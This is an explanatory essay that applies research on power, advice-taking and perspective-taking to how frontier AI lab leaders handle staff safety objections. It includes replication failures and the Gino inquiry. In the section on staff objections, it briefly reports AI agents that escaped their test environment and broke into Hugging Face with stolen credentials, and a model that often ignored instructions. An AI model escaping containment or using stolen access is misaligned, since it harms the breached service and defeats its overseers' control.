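# Power at frontier AI labs and how their leaders respond to internal safety objections

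## The question and the terms it needs

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. They said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

A handful of people run the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and psychologists have studied for more than twenty years how power affects the people who hold it. The 2023 review *On power and its corrupting effects* gives the usual answer, that power may make people worse at seeing other people's points of view and that powerful people tend to discount advice because they are overconfident and less trusting. Would such research have led anyone to expect a dispute like the one at OpenAI, and does power explain that dispute?

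Answering yes to the first question would not settle the second. A company racing its competitors has commercial reasons to dismiss a request for delay, regardless of how power has affected its chief executive. Employees whose job is to look for danger will clash with managers who have a product to ship. Some people who raise safety concerns also break company rules. To an outsider, disputes with these causes can look much like the ones a psychologist of power would predict.

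### The labs and what their staff object to

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the usual examples. A safety objection is a statement by someone inside such a company that a decision, a product or a practice is unsafe.

Some objections concern release dates, as when a researcher thinks a model isn't ready but the company means to ship it anyway. Companies do sometimes hold a model back. OpenAI cancelled the release of Astra 6.1 in 2026 because it judged the model unreliable and found that it often ignored instructions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Other objections concern testing and who does it. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three dismissed researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, urged OpenAI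 to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors within the company. They also argued that no lab should make its models harder to monitor while it still relies on monitoring to keep them safe.

Staff objections can also concern security. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped their test environment and used stolen login details to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Staff may also object that a safety team has too few people or too little computing power. The broadest complaint is about pace, and Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees who signed a petition about it.

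Some safety objections are much easier to check than others. An engineer can demonstrate a security hole, but nobody can demonstrate in the same way that the whole industry is moving too fast. That objection rests on a forecast about machines that don't exist yet, and well-informed people disagree about the forecast.

### Power held and power felt

Power is control over resources or outcomes that other people depend on. Tost (2015), in *When, why, and how do powerholders "feel the power"?*, uses nearly the same definition, "asymmetric control over valued resources". Tost includes money, job security, information, approval and a say in decisions among these resources.

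Status, as distinct from power, is the respect other people have for someone. Tost imagines a respected team member, Pat, who gives a colleague, Sandy, an order that Sandy would rather not follow. Pat may well prevail if Sandy wants Pat's approval or the team's, because Pat then has something to withhold. Otherwise, being respected doesn't help Pat get the order followed. Similarly, a celebrated safety researcher's fame probably won't sway a chief executive unless the executive needs something the researcher can withhold, such as a skill that rivals would pay for.

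Power on this definition is also relative, and several people in one company can hold different kinds of it. A chief executive can dismiss a researcher, a board may be able to dismiss the chief executive, and investors control money that the board and chief executive need. Control is concentrated when one person or a small group can decide for the company and nobody can easily overrule or remove them. All of this is formal power, which rests on votes, office or contract. Outsiders can often learn much about it from a company's charter and filings.

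Felt power is a person's sense of being able to control what happens to others. It doesn't always match formal power. Tost notes that some people feel powerful whatever their job, and researchers have also described people in charge who feel powerless. Psychologists reviewing the field have mostly assumed that people who hold power reliably feel powerful, but Tost sees substantial reasons to doubt this. Contrary to the usual prediction, Tost argues that when people who hold power feel it, they are likely to feel responsible too, which makes them more responsive to others' views.

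Psychology experiments on power are hard to apply to AI companies because many of them change how powerful a volunteer feels, while a lab's public record shows who holds the votes and the offices. A founder whom nobody can remove may still feel at the mercy of competitors and regulators, and no outsider can measure that feeling.

*A two-factor scale of perceived power* (Kim and May, 2025) further divides the feeling of power, with one set of questionnaire items about power over others ("People take orders from me") and another about the power to resist influence ("I can ignore others when I make my decisions"). The power to resist seems more relevant to safety objections, because every chief executive can give orders, but labs differ in whether anyone can make the chief executive change course.

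### Understanding an objection and being moved by it

Perspective-taking is working out what another person sees, knows, wants or feels. *Perspective-Taking and Reactions Toward Poor Performers in Groups*, a 2025 review, distinguishes it from empathy by treating it as an intellectual process rather than an emotional reaction. According to the review, researchers usually measure how intensely people engage in perspective-taking and seldom look at the particular conclusions they reach. Someone can therefore score high and still misjudge the other person.

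Advice-taking is changing one's own judgment in response to someone else's. It differs from perspective-taking, which is understanding how someone else sees things, and a leader can do either without the other. A chief executive may understand a researcher's objection perfectly and still reject it because the risk looks small or because a rival would release a similar model anyway. A leader who trusts the head of security may follow a recommendation without grasping the reasons for it. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See et al., 2011) reports an experiment that measured both. People's ratings of their own perspective-taking did not predict how far they moved towards advice. So a finding that power reduces perspective-taking does not by itself show that powerful people ignore advice.

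Psychologists have a standard way of putting a number on advice-taking. A volunteer estimates some quantity, sees another person's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the volunteer moves:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a manager thinks a safety test will take 100 hours, an engineer says 160, and the manager settles on 115. The manager moved 15 hours out of a possible 60, so the weight is 15/60 = 0.25. A weight of 0 means the manager ignored the engineer, and a weight of 1 means the manager adopted the engineer's figure.

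A weight of a quarter is low, but not extremely low. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets from 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. Most people, powerful or not, trust themselves more than they trust an adviser, so any claim about the effect of power has to be that powerful people discount advice more than others do.

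Bailey and colleagues treat 0.5 as the rational weight, because independent errors partly cancel when people average their estimates. If the test takes 130 hours, the manager and the engineer have each missed by 30 in opposite directions, so their average is exactly right and the manager's final figure is 15 hours short. But if the test takes 90 hours, the manager's first guess was only 10 hours out, and listening to the engineer made the estimate worse. See and colleagues point out that people who are substantially more accurate than others should rely more on their own judgment. But people usually can't tell whether they are more accurate, and their confidence is a poor guide.

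In Bailey and colleagues' data, volunteers' impression of an adviser predicted how much weight they gave the advice better than its actual accuracy did. They moved 48% of the way toward the advice when the description of the adviser suggested it would be good, and 32% when the description suggested it would be poor. A lab leader who already considers someone an alarmist may therefore give a sound warning very little weight.

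The formula can give zero weight to advice that people used. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, showed that when advice came close to people's own estimate, they often left the estimate alone but felt surer of it. Researchers also usually record a move away from the advice as zero, so defiance and indifference look the same. The formula also needs numerical estimates, so it does not cover a choice between shipping a model and holding it back. In 111 of the 129 samples that Bailey and colleagues pooled, people received the advice through a computer, whereas a lab leader may have worked with the objector for years.

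A request for delay comes closest to the experimental set-up. If staff ask for eight more weeks of testing and the chief executive, whose stated plan included none, grants two, the calculation again gives 0.25. But the chief executive may have intended all along to grant two, in which case the staff changed nothing. Or the staff may have convinced the chief executive that eight weeks was right, but a competitor's launch date limited the delay to two. The number measures only what the chief executive did, so it can't show whether the staff changed the chief executive's mind.

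### Four parts of receptivity

It therefore helps to divide a leader's receptivity to safety objections into four parts, any of which can fail while the others hold.

- Hearing: a tester's report that a model deceives its users reaches the chief executive before the launch and not after it.
- Weighing: the chief executive asks what would follow if the tester were right, and can say which piece of evidence would change the decision.
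- Acting: the company delays the launch, repairs the model or restricts who can use it.
- Not punishing: the tester keeps the same job, pay and access to information, whether or not the objection succeeded.

Hearing can fail even when a chief executive carefully weighs every objection, because staff may raise too few to keep the executive well informed. Research by Elizabeth Morrison and Kelly See, as summarised by the business school NYU Stern, found that employees who felt they had little power at work tended to stay silent, but much less so when they saw their supervisor as open to input. Silence in a lab is therefore hard to interpret, since contented and frightened staff may both be silent.

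A leader can also act on an objection without weighing it, for example by granting a short delay to calm the staff, or weigh it long and honestly and then do nothing. Punishing someone for objecting does most of its damage later, when other employees hear about it. One dismissal may lead them to withhold many warnings, and the company will never know it missed them. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed worried that their own case had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

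Punishment is the hardest of the four to establish because it also depends on motive. Retaliation means punishing someone for raising a concern. Disciplining someone for leaking a document is not retaliation, even if they raised a concern the week before. A manager can have both reasons at once and may not know which one led to the decision.

Refusing an objection is not in itself a failure, because the objection may be wrong. The people who raise it may lack information that the leader has, or may overestimate the danger they study. Objections may also contradict one another. For example, one researcher may think a release reckless, while another thinks that holding it back would let a less careful company take the lead. A leader who accepted every objection would never release anything, and a safety team that never raised a false alarm would probably be missing real dangers. We can therefore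 infer little about a leader from a single refusal. We can infer more if the leader never heard the argument or cannot restate it, or if the leader rejects strong and weak objections at about the same rate.

Outsiders can rarely check any of this, because test results, model designs and security details are confidential, often for good reasons, and companies usually don't explain why they dismissed someone. According to ABC News, OpenAI said that its dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave no reason more specific than the handling of sensitive information. The researchers gave a detailed account, but they have a stake in the answer, and they say that some of the allegations being circulated were never put to them.

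A less obvious problem with the public record is that it over-represents failed objections. Employees may resign, write an open letter or talk to a reporter when an objection fails, but they have less reason to go public when it succeeds and, for example, a launch is delayed by a month.

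## The first experiments on power and listening, 2003–2012

In an experiment, unlike in the public record, the researcher sees all the advice a volunteer receives, including the advice the volunteer takes. Many of the experiments on power and listening draw on a theory that Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson set out in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (2003). They argue that power brings rewards and freedom, which put people in a state that favours action. In their theory, powerful people feel good, notice possible rewards, judge quickly and hold back less. People without power face threats and constraints, so they watch for danger, think more carefully and pay more attention to what others want.

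Keltner and colleagues cited evidence that powerful people interrupt and tease more, take second helpings more readily, eat more messily and judge other people's attitudes less accurately. They also cited a study of US Supreme Court opinions, which found that justices writing for a minority reasoned in a more complex way than justices writing for a unanimous court. That fits the theory, but a justice who has lost the vote also has more to explain, and unanimous cases may be easier. Keltner and colleagues expected power to have weaker effects on people who must account for their decisions or whose position is insecure, which would include a chief executive whom the board might dismiss.

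Fiske (1993), in *Controlling other people*, offered an older explanation that doesn't depend on a special state of mind. She argued that people watch whoever controls their future because this helps them predict and influence what happens to them. Powerful people have less reason to watch those below them. They can get what they want without doing so, they are often too busy, and those with a strong need to dominate may not want to.

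These theories lead to different expectations about a chief executive. If attention follows dependence, the chief executive will listen to an engineer whom the company cannot replace and neglect the others. A lighter workload might also help the chief executive listen. If power makes people bold in general, the chief executive may listen poorly even to the irreplaceable engineer.

There was also reason to expect power to make people listen more. See and colleagues acknowledged that earlier studies had found powerful people to be good at concentrating on whatever serves their goals. Powerful people who want to be right would therefore have good reason to use accurate advice.

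### Making volunteers feel powerful

Researchers can't put randomly chosen people in charge of a company, so they mostly tried to change how powerful their volunteers felt. Later studies borrowed a method, which psychologists call power priming, from *From power to action* by Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee (2003). Volunteers in the high-power group write a few sentences about a time when they had power over someone, and those in the low-power group write about a time when someone had power over them. Some studies add a control group, who write about a neutral topic, such as a trip to the supermarket. Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee assumed that nearly everyone has power at some time, and that the experience changes people while it lasts.

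Priming is useful because researchers can choose at random which volunteers to make feel powerful, whereas the people who reach the top of an ordinary company may have been poor listeners all along. The drawback is that the volunteers usually hold no power over anyone during the task. They only remember having held it, perhaps while babysitting or captaining a school team.

### Seeing things from the other side

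*Power and Perspectives Not Taken* by Galinsky, Magee, Inesi and colleagues (2006) reported four experiments and a correlational study. In the first experiment, volunteers drew a capital E on their own foreheads. A person can draw the E so that it reads correctly from their own perspective, which makes it backwards to anyone facing them, or so that it reads correctly to the other person. The high-power group drew it from their own perspective more often than the low-power group did.

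The task is clever because it tests whether people consider an onlooker's view without being prompted, so it shows little about what they could do if prompted. Someone who draws an E that looks backwards to an onlooker could presumably turn it round on request, and a chief executive who hasn't considered how a launch looks to the safety team could likewise ask them.

In the next two experiments, volunteers knew something that another person didn't, and judged how that person would take a remark. The high-power volunteers allowed less for the other person's ignorance and tended to assume that the remark would sound the same to others as it did to them. Executives can easily make this mistake, since they know a great deal that their staff do not. One who knows that a launch date is provisional may not realise that everyone else has taken it as final.

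In the last experiment, volunteers identified the emotions that other people were expressing, and those in the high-power group made more mistakes than a control group. The other three experiments compared high power with low power, so their results could have arisen because remembering a time when someone had power over them made the low-power group unusually attentive. Only the experiment on emotions suggests that high power made people do worse. In the correlational study, people who scored higher on a measure of power tended to score lower on perspective-taking.

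### Power, confidence and advice

See and colleagues tested advice-taking directly, which the perspective-taking experiments had not done. They first surveyed 208 people who were about to start a graduate business degree, most of whom still worked full-time. Participants rated their confidence in their own judgment and their power at work, including their say over pay, hiring and firing. An average of four coworkers per participant then rated how open that person was to reconsidering decisions and how much he or she used coworkers' opinions.

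Those who reported more power got slightly lower ratings for advice-taking (standardised coefficient −0.12). Each extra point on the six-point power scale went with a drop of about 0.05 points on the six-point advice scale, so people at the top of the power scale would score only about a quarter of a point lower than people at the bottom. This result depends on adjustments for the person's gender, how long the coworkers had known the person and whether they thought the person a good leader. Without the adjustments, the correlation was −0.09, too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

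In their survey, See and colleagues used ratings from each person's peers and team members but excluded direct reports, whose experience matters most for safety objections. A manager who listened to equals but ignored subordinates would therefore have scored well.

A survey also can't establish causation. Confident people may be more likely to win promotion, or may describe the same job as more powerful. See and colleagues add that people in senior roles may think others expect them to look certain and manage without advice. If so, they may be mistaken, because coworkers tended to rate the same people as good leaders and as open to advice. The coefficient for that relationship was 0.56, by far the largest in the analysis, although the same coworkers supplied both ratings.

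In the second study, 63 undergraduates estimated the tuition fees at seven American universities, saw estimates supposedly made by another student, and then gave final answers. The estimates they saw were almost exactly right every time. The undergraduates also rated how much power they generally had in their relationships, and those who felt more powerful moved less towards the advice. The coefficient was −0.32, a much stronger association than in the survey of working people.

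Only the remaining two studies used priming, so only they can show that feeling powerful causes people to discount advice. In one, 254 adults estimated the value of coins in jars from online photographs. Each then wrote about having power, lacking power or recent meals. Afterwards they saw estimates that were again correct. The average weight of advice was 0.19 in the high-power group, 0.26 in the control group and 0.28 in the low-power group. The control and low-power groups hardly differed, so the result seems to come from feeling powerful rather than feeling powerless.

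The last study repeated the tuition task with 126 undergraduates, but the advice now came from real students, who were sometimes wrong. The weight of advice was 0.19 in the high-power group and 0.25 in the low-power group. The two groups started out about equally accurate, but after seeing the advice, the high-power group missed the true fees by an average of $10,015 and the low-power group by $8,748. That difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.086). If every volunteer had averaged their own estimate with the adviser's, the high-power group would have come $1,542 closer to the truth and the low-power group $498 closer, a difference that was statistically significant. High-power volunteers also overestimated how many of the seven fees they had got right, by an average of 2.8, compared with 2.1 for low-power volunteers.

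See and colleagues thought confidence explained these results, and tested this by putting both power and confidence in the same equation. If power reduces advice-taking only by making people surer of themselves, it should make no difference among people who are equally sure. Adding confidence shrank the coefficient for power from −0.12 to −0.07 in the survey, from −0.32 to −0.17 in the second study, and from −0.21 to −0.11 in the last. The remaining coefficients in these three studies were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

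Confidence therefore accounts for a little under half of the measured effect in three of the four studies, and the rest may be noise. In the coin-jar study it accounts for much less, because the coefficient changed only from −0.16 to −0.14 and stayed significant. The researchers randomly assigned power but not confidence, so something correlated with confidence might be causing the effect instead.

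Perspective-taking did worse as an explanation. In the coin-jar study, participants rated their own perspective-taking on a six-question questionnaire. Their ratings did not predict advice-taking (coefficient 0.07) and had no detectable relation to confidence (0.06). See and colleagues also tested mood in the second study and found no role for it.

In See and colleagues' evidence, people discounted advice because they felt sure of their answers, and how well they thought they understood other people had nothing to do with it. This differs from the usual account, in which powerful people stop listening because they stop seeing how matters look to others. If confidence is the cause, helping an overconfident chief executive understand how worried the staff are may achieve little, while a list of the executive's past forecasts and their outcomes might achieve more. But See and colleagues measured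 perspective-taking with a questionnaire about people's general habits, which people do not always judge well, and they did not test the unprompted kind that the forehead task measures.

### Why powerful people might ignore experts

It is sensible to ignore some advisers. In *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012) tested whether power merely makes people more selective, so that they discount bad advice and keep the good.

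In their first experiment, 107 students estimated people's weights from photographs and earned a dollar for each estimate within ten pounds. They received advice that was always within 5% of the true weight. High-power students ignored it completely in 66% of their judgments, compared with 34% for the control group and 26% for the low-power group.

The next two experiments varied the adviser's quality. In the second, with 132 students, some volunteers learned that their adviser had done ten practice rounds with feedback. In the third, with 199 students, the adviser was either an average performer or among the top 5%. The table gives the share of judgments in which volunteers ignored the advice altogether.

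| Adviser | High-power volunteers | Low-power volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| No practice (second experiment) | 68% | 23% |
| Ten practice rounds (second experiment) | 76% | 9% |
| Average performer (third experiment) | 53% | 31% |
| Top 5% (third experiment) | 56% | 7% |

Low-power volunteers listened much more to the better advisers than to ordinary ones, while high-power volunteers treated the two about the same. For a lab, this would be worse than a general reluctance to take advice. A chief executive who discounted every warning by half could still rank them, but one who ignored expertise would lose the main way to tell a serious warning from a mistaken one.

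Tost and colleagues explain the result through competition. Needing an expert's advice gives the expert some power over the decision-maker, and powerful people are reluctant to give power up. They therefore treat the advice as a contest over who is right, which makes them surer of their own answer. A novice poses no such threat, so powerful people ignore a novice's advice just because it isn't worth much.

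In the third experiment, high-power volunteers with an expert adviser reported feeling more competitive than low-power volunteers with one (5.7 against 4.3 on a seven-point scale). With an average adviser, the two groups scored almost the same. But the questions were about whether competing would be enjoyable and whether keeping score matters in games, so they measured a general mood rather than rivalry with the adviser. The volunteers also answered them after giving their final estimates, and overruling an expert may make people feel competitive.

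The fourth experiment avoided that problem by creating the rivalry. All 202 volunteers, adults taking part online, wrote about having power. Before showing them the advice, Tost and colleagues told them they would later either compete or cooperate with the adviser. Those who expected to compete ignored 39% of the advice from top performers and 37% of the advice from average ones. Those who expected to cooperate ignored 15% of the advice from top performers and 36% of the advice from average ones. They also felt less confident when the adviser was a top performer.

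This is good evidence that cooperation makes people who feel powerful more willing to use expert advice. But everyone in the experiment had recalled having power, so the comparison cannot show that power makes people competitive. If the result holds outside the laboratory, a chief executive may be more likely to resist researchers whose job is to block a launch than researchers who share responsibility for releasing a safe model.

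Powerful people may also ignore experts out of self-interest. Tost and colleagues point out that relying on others can make a leader look unsure or incompetent, so leaders may sacrifice some accuracy to protect their position. This would be a calculated choice rather than a bias, and raising doubts about their judgment might make them even less willing to listen.

The difference in the size of the effects is harder to explain. Tost and colleagues' second experiment and See and colleagues' third study both used jars of coins. In Tost and colleagues' experiment, the average weight of advice was 0.63 in the low-power group and 0.14 in the high-power group, a gap more than five times the one See and colleagues found. The experiments differed in several ways, including that Tost and colleagues recruited students and paid for accuracy. But payment gives everyone more reason to use good advice,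 so we would not expect it to make powerful people more stubborn. With estimates this far apart, nobody could say in 2012 how much power affects people's use of advice, even on this one task.

### Leaders who talk while others keep quiet

In all these experiments the advice appeared on a screen whether or not the volunteer wanted it, but at work someone has to decide to give it. Tost, Gino and Larrick asked in *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (2013) whether a leader's sense of power affects how much the leader hears.

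In one experiment, 20 teams of business students and undergraduates took part in a simulated climb of Mount Everest. Each member had different information, such as the weather forecast or the climbers' health, and the team had to combine it to decide whether to go on. The day before, half the leaders wrote about a time when they had power over someone. Their teammates later estimated that these leaders had done 33% of the talking, compared with 19% for the other leaders. An equal share in a team of five is 20%. Teammates also found the leaders who had written about power less open to ideas. Those leaders' teams achieved 59% of their goals, compared with 76% for the other teams.

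The second study separated feeling powerful from holding a title. Forty-eight teams of three tried to solve a murder mystery. All three members had the same 45 clues, and another eight clues were each known to only one member, so a team that didn't share those eight would probably accuse the wrong suspect. One member of each team wrote either about having power or about a trip to the supermarket, and in half the teams this member also wore a name tag marked "LEADER".

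Priming hurt only the teams with a titled leader. Three of the 12 teams whose leader had recalled power identified the murderer, compared with nine of the 12 whose leader had written about the supermarket. Members of the teams with primed leaders also learned fewer of the eight unshared clues, an average of 4.2 compared with 5.4. In teams where nobody wore the tag, priming made little difference to how much the primed member talked or whether the team got the right answer.

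Tost and colleagues infer that teammates put up with domineering behaviour from someone with a title and resist it from anyone else. This matters for the labs because their chief executives all have titles. The behaviour was mild, so a leader could do this much harm without being thought a bully. Teammates rated the style of primed members, with or without the tag, as more autocratic, but the average rating was only 1.7 on a seven-point scale, against 1.4 for the rest.

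This fits poorly with Tost's later argument that people who hold power and feel powerful tend to feel responsible for others. A leader with a name tag has a title but almost no control over anyone's pay or prospects, so perhaps the responsibility comes only with real control, though the experiment can't show whether it does.

The third study tested a remedy, in which some leaders read in a short note that everyone on the team had something unique to contribute and that hearing all of their views could be critical. Thirty-eight teams of four chose a chief financial officer from three candidates, and again only a team that shared its information was likely to find the best one. Without the note, none of the nine teams with a primed leader chose correctly, compared with five of the nine with an unprimed leader. With the note, primed and unprimed leaders talked about the same amount, and their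 teams did about equally well. The number of teams was small, and the test of whether the note changed the effect of power on the teams' choices fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.08).

The remedy fits Fiske's idea that powerful people neglect those they don't think they need. It also suggests that a leader can correct the habit fairly easily. A chief executive who believes that the safety team knows something the company can't learn elsewhere may listen to the team without being taught humility.

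These studies deal with whether leaders hear advice, which comes before weighing it or acting on it. A leader who does most of the talking may sincerely believe that nobody objects. But Tost and colleagues measured talking time from teammates' estimates and did not record the discussions, so they could not tell which warnings went unspoken. They also chose tasks that a team can solve only by pooling information. They accept that a dominant leader might do less harm, or even some good, in a crisis or when the leader knows far more than the rest of the team. Some chief executives of AI labs may think they are in both situations.

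### What researchers believed by 2012 and what they had tested

By 2012 several research teams had reported that power makes people more confident, worse at taking in other people's views and less willing to use advice. See and colleagues thought their findings would apply in organisations where decisions have real consequences. Tost and colleagues suggested making power more equal at work and moving decisions down to people who feel less powerful and so listen more.

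The evidence was much narrower than those recommendations. Most volunteers were students, and the main exceptions were two groups of adults online and the working people in See and colleagues' survey. In Tost and colleagues' advice experiments, volunteers could earn at most six dollars for accurate estimates. None of the experiments put anyone in charge of another person's job or involved a chief executive. Management researchers were studying chief executives separately.

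Research in real workplaces had a different weakness, which Sturm and Antonakis raised in their review *Interpersonal Power*: much of it could not separate the effects of power from the traits of people who seek it. If the people who want to run companies already dislike advice, chief executives will be poor listeners even if power has no effect on them. The cause may not matter for predicting how a particular leader will respond to an objection, but it matters a great deal for choosing a remedy, because weakening a chief executive's control would not change a lifelong dislike of advice.

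Later researchers failed to repeat some of the priming results, and Harvard investigated Gino over data in other papers. Even if every result had held up, the estimation tasks would be a poor model of a safety objection in one respect, because the adviser gave only a number and the volunteer could not ask for reasons. An engineer who thinks a model is unsafe can usually explain why, and a leader who has doubts can ask to see the tests.

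## Failed replications and conditions on the effect, 2013–2026

### Repeating the perspective-taking experiments

In 2014, twenty research teams in the United States and Canada repeated one of Galinsky and colleagues' 2006 experiments on power and perspective-taking. Including an online group, the repeat had about 70 times as many volunteers as the original. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) reported the result along with repeats of nine other psychological findings.

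Volunteers wrote the usual priming essay about having or lacking power, then imagined a bad meal at a restaurant that a colleague's friend had recommended. In the story, the colleague emails the friend that the place was "marvelous, just marvelous". The volunteers knew this was sarcasm, but the friend had no way of knowing. The volunteers rated how sincere the friend would think the message was, so a higher rating meant they took more account of what the friend didn't know.

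| | Volunteers | Low-power average | High-power average | Effect size *d* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 42 | 4.84 | 3.74 | 0.77 (0.12 to 1.41) |
| Many Labs 3 | 2,969 | 3.80 | 3.75 | 0.03 (−0.04 to 0.10) |

The effect size *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary. A *d* of 0.77 would put the average high-power volunteer below about 78% of the low-power group, while a *d* of 0.03 would put that volunteer below about 51%, which is almost no difference. The 95% interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, so the Many Labs 3 data are consistent with at most a tiny effect on this task.

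High-power volunteers gave almost the same ratings in both studies. The original result came from the high ratings given by its low-power group, which had only about twenty people. The larger study also gives no sign that recalling powerlessness makes people unusually attentive to others.

The volunteers in Many Labs 3 did up to ten tasks in about half an hour, in random order, so other tasks may have interfered with the priming, although the original volunteers also did two unrelated tasks between the essay and the email. The students in Many Labs 3 were paying enough attention to show a large effect (*d* = 0.88) on the Stroop task, in which people are slower to name the colour of a word when the word names a different colour. Volunteers who wrote longer essays about power showed no larger effect than the rest. Ebersole and colleagues had asked the original researchers for their materials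 and advice, and they thank Galinsky and Inesi for suggestions on the design.

Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, tested the better-known task, omitted from Many Labs 3, in which people draw an E on their foreheads. They repeated it in person and ran adapted versions online with American and British volunteers. Only the American online group leaned in the predicted direction. Overall, the odds ratio was 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.33.

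The odds are the number of people who draw the E from their own viewpoint divided by the number who don't. If 30 people in 100 do so, the odds are 30/70, or 0.43. An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's, so a ratio of 1 means that the groups do not differ. The published abstract does not specify which group's odds were divided by the other's, so 0.85 may mean that powerful volunteers were slightly less or slightly more self-centred.

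Either way, the interval is wide. If 30% of one group drew the E from their own viewpoint, the share in the other group could be anything from 19% to 36%. Power therefore probably doesn't double or halve the odds, but it could raise or lower them modestly or have no effect. Converting both projects' results to the same scale with a standard formula, *d* = ln(odds ratio) × √3/π, gives an interval about 0.49 wide for the forehead task and 0.14 for the email task. Many Labs 3 is good evidence against a worthwhile effect, but the forehead replications leave the question mostly unresolved.

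Neither project repeated the experiment on recognising emotions, the only one of the original four to suggest harm from high power itself. The failed replications also don't apply directly to advice-taking, because See and colleagues found no link between it and people's rated perspective-taking.

### Doubts about power priming

Most of the advice experiments relied on priming, as the email experiment did, so doubts about priming matter for them too. A study of golf shows what those doubts are.

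Burgmer and Englich reported in 2012 that people who had recalled having power putted golf balls much better than a control group (*d* = 0.71). Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues tried to repeat this in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* (2015). In their first attempt, with 73 students, the high-power group sank an average of 4.25 of eight putts and the control group 4.05. In the second, with 70 students and twice the distance, the averages were 2.31 and 1.71. Neither difference was statistically significant. Across these and two online experiments in which people traced drawings in a mirror (603 people in all), the effect was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.22.

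The original golf study was small, and its interval ran from 0.03 to 1.38, so the data were consistent with anything from a negligible effect to an enormous one. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. With 42 volunteers split evenly, as in the email experiment, a difference has to reach about 0.62 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.2, most studies of that size would find no significant effect, and any that did would overstate it at least threefold. Journals are more likely to publish positive results, so readers would mostly see the overstatements. The advice experiments that used priming were larger, with between 107 and 254 volunteers each, so they have this problem to a lesser degree.

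It is also unclear whether priming makes people feel powerful. Cusack and colleagues had two people rate the essays from their first experiment without knowing which group had written them. On an eight-point scale, the high-power essays scored 5.43 for power, and the control essays, which described an ordinary conversation from the day before, scored 1.25. But the two groups reported having felt about equally in charge of the situations they described. The high-power writers averaged 3.53 on a five-point scale and the control writers 3.27, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second experiment, the high-power writers did report feeling more in charge, but they still didn't putt significantly better.

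Even when a power prime works, it only makes volunteers feel powerful. They have no decision to answer for and nothing to lose if the feeling is mistaken, whereas a chief executive holds power for years over employees who want to keep their jobs.

The essay may also reveal what the researcher is looking for. Volunteers who have just written about having power over another person may guess that the study is about power and act as they imagine a powerful person would, for example by sticking to an answer. This might produce a positive result, but it can't explain why replications fail, because their volunteers write the same essays and could guess just as easily.

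Researchers disagree about whether failed replications count against the original work. Mayiwar and Lai (2019) repeated an experiment in which volunteers recalled having either power over others or freedom from other people's influence. In an invited reply, *Social and Personal Power*, the original researchers concluded that the new results largely supported their own. They blamed an unreliable measure for the weaker results on stereotyping, and a change in the instructions for the lack of any effect on people's readiness to act. They may be right about both, but if a small change in instructions can remove an effect in the laboratory, we have less reason to expect the effect in a boardroom.

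### The inquiry into Francesca Gino

Gino co-authored the 2012 paper on power and expert advice and the 2013 paper on domineering leaders. In June 2023, after an 18-month investigation, Harvard placed her on leave and asked for four articles to be retracted over concerns about data tampering, according to *About 'Many Co-Authors'*, by Bazerman, Minson and colleagues. The Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP reports that the investigation concluded that she had intentionally committed misconduct. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies the allegations.

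Neither of the papers on power is among the four faulted papers. According to *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026), those four date from 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020, and the 2012 paper is not that year's paper on advice.

In November 2026 a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight claims in Gino's lawsuit against the university (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). The judge wrote that Harvard's decision to punish her had a "substantial contemporaneous evidentiary basis", but stressed that the ruling did not determine whether she had committed misconduct. Later that month Gino asked the judge to reconsider one claim, for breach of contract. She argues that only the 2020 paper fell within Harvard's six-year limit on allegations, and that the finding about that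 paper relied on a timeline of computer files that both sides' forensic experts disputed. Harvard's counterclaim for defamation, which alleges that she gave the university a falsified dataset, is still pending.

Six of Gino's co-authors set up a website, Many Co-Authors, to record where the data in all her papers came from. They asked all 143 of her co-authors about each study, including whether Gino had been involved in collecting the data. The site posts the answers without checking them, and Gino's involvement in a study is not in itself evidence of a problem. In the 2012 advice paper, Tost and colleagues thank research centres at Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina for support and facilities, but this acknowledgement does not establish who ran each experiment.

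The inquiry therefore gives no specific reason to reject either paper on power. As with any striking results, other researchers should repeat them before anyone relies on them. See and colleagues, who worked without Gino, also found support for the more basic claim that feeling powerful makes people discount advice.

### Power as a responsibility

Some later researchers asked which powerful people ignore advice, rather than whether powerful people do so in general. In *Whether Power Holders Construe Their Power as Responsibility or Opportunity*, De Wit, Scheepers and colleagues (2017) proposed that it depends on how people think of their power. Those who see it as an opportunity think about what it lets them do and may find advice a constraint, while those who see it as a responsibility think about what they have to take care of and may welcome help.

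Their first study surveyed 49 supervisors in Australia, Malaysia and Israel, along with 54 of their subordinates. The supervisors rated how powerful they felt and how they saw their power, and the subordinates rated how readily their supervisor took advice. The subordinates' ratings fill a gap in See and colleagues' survey, which left out direct reports.

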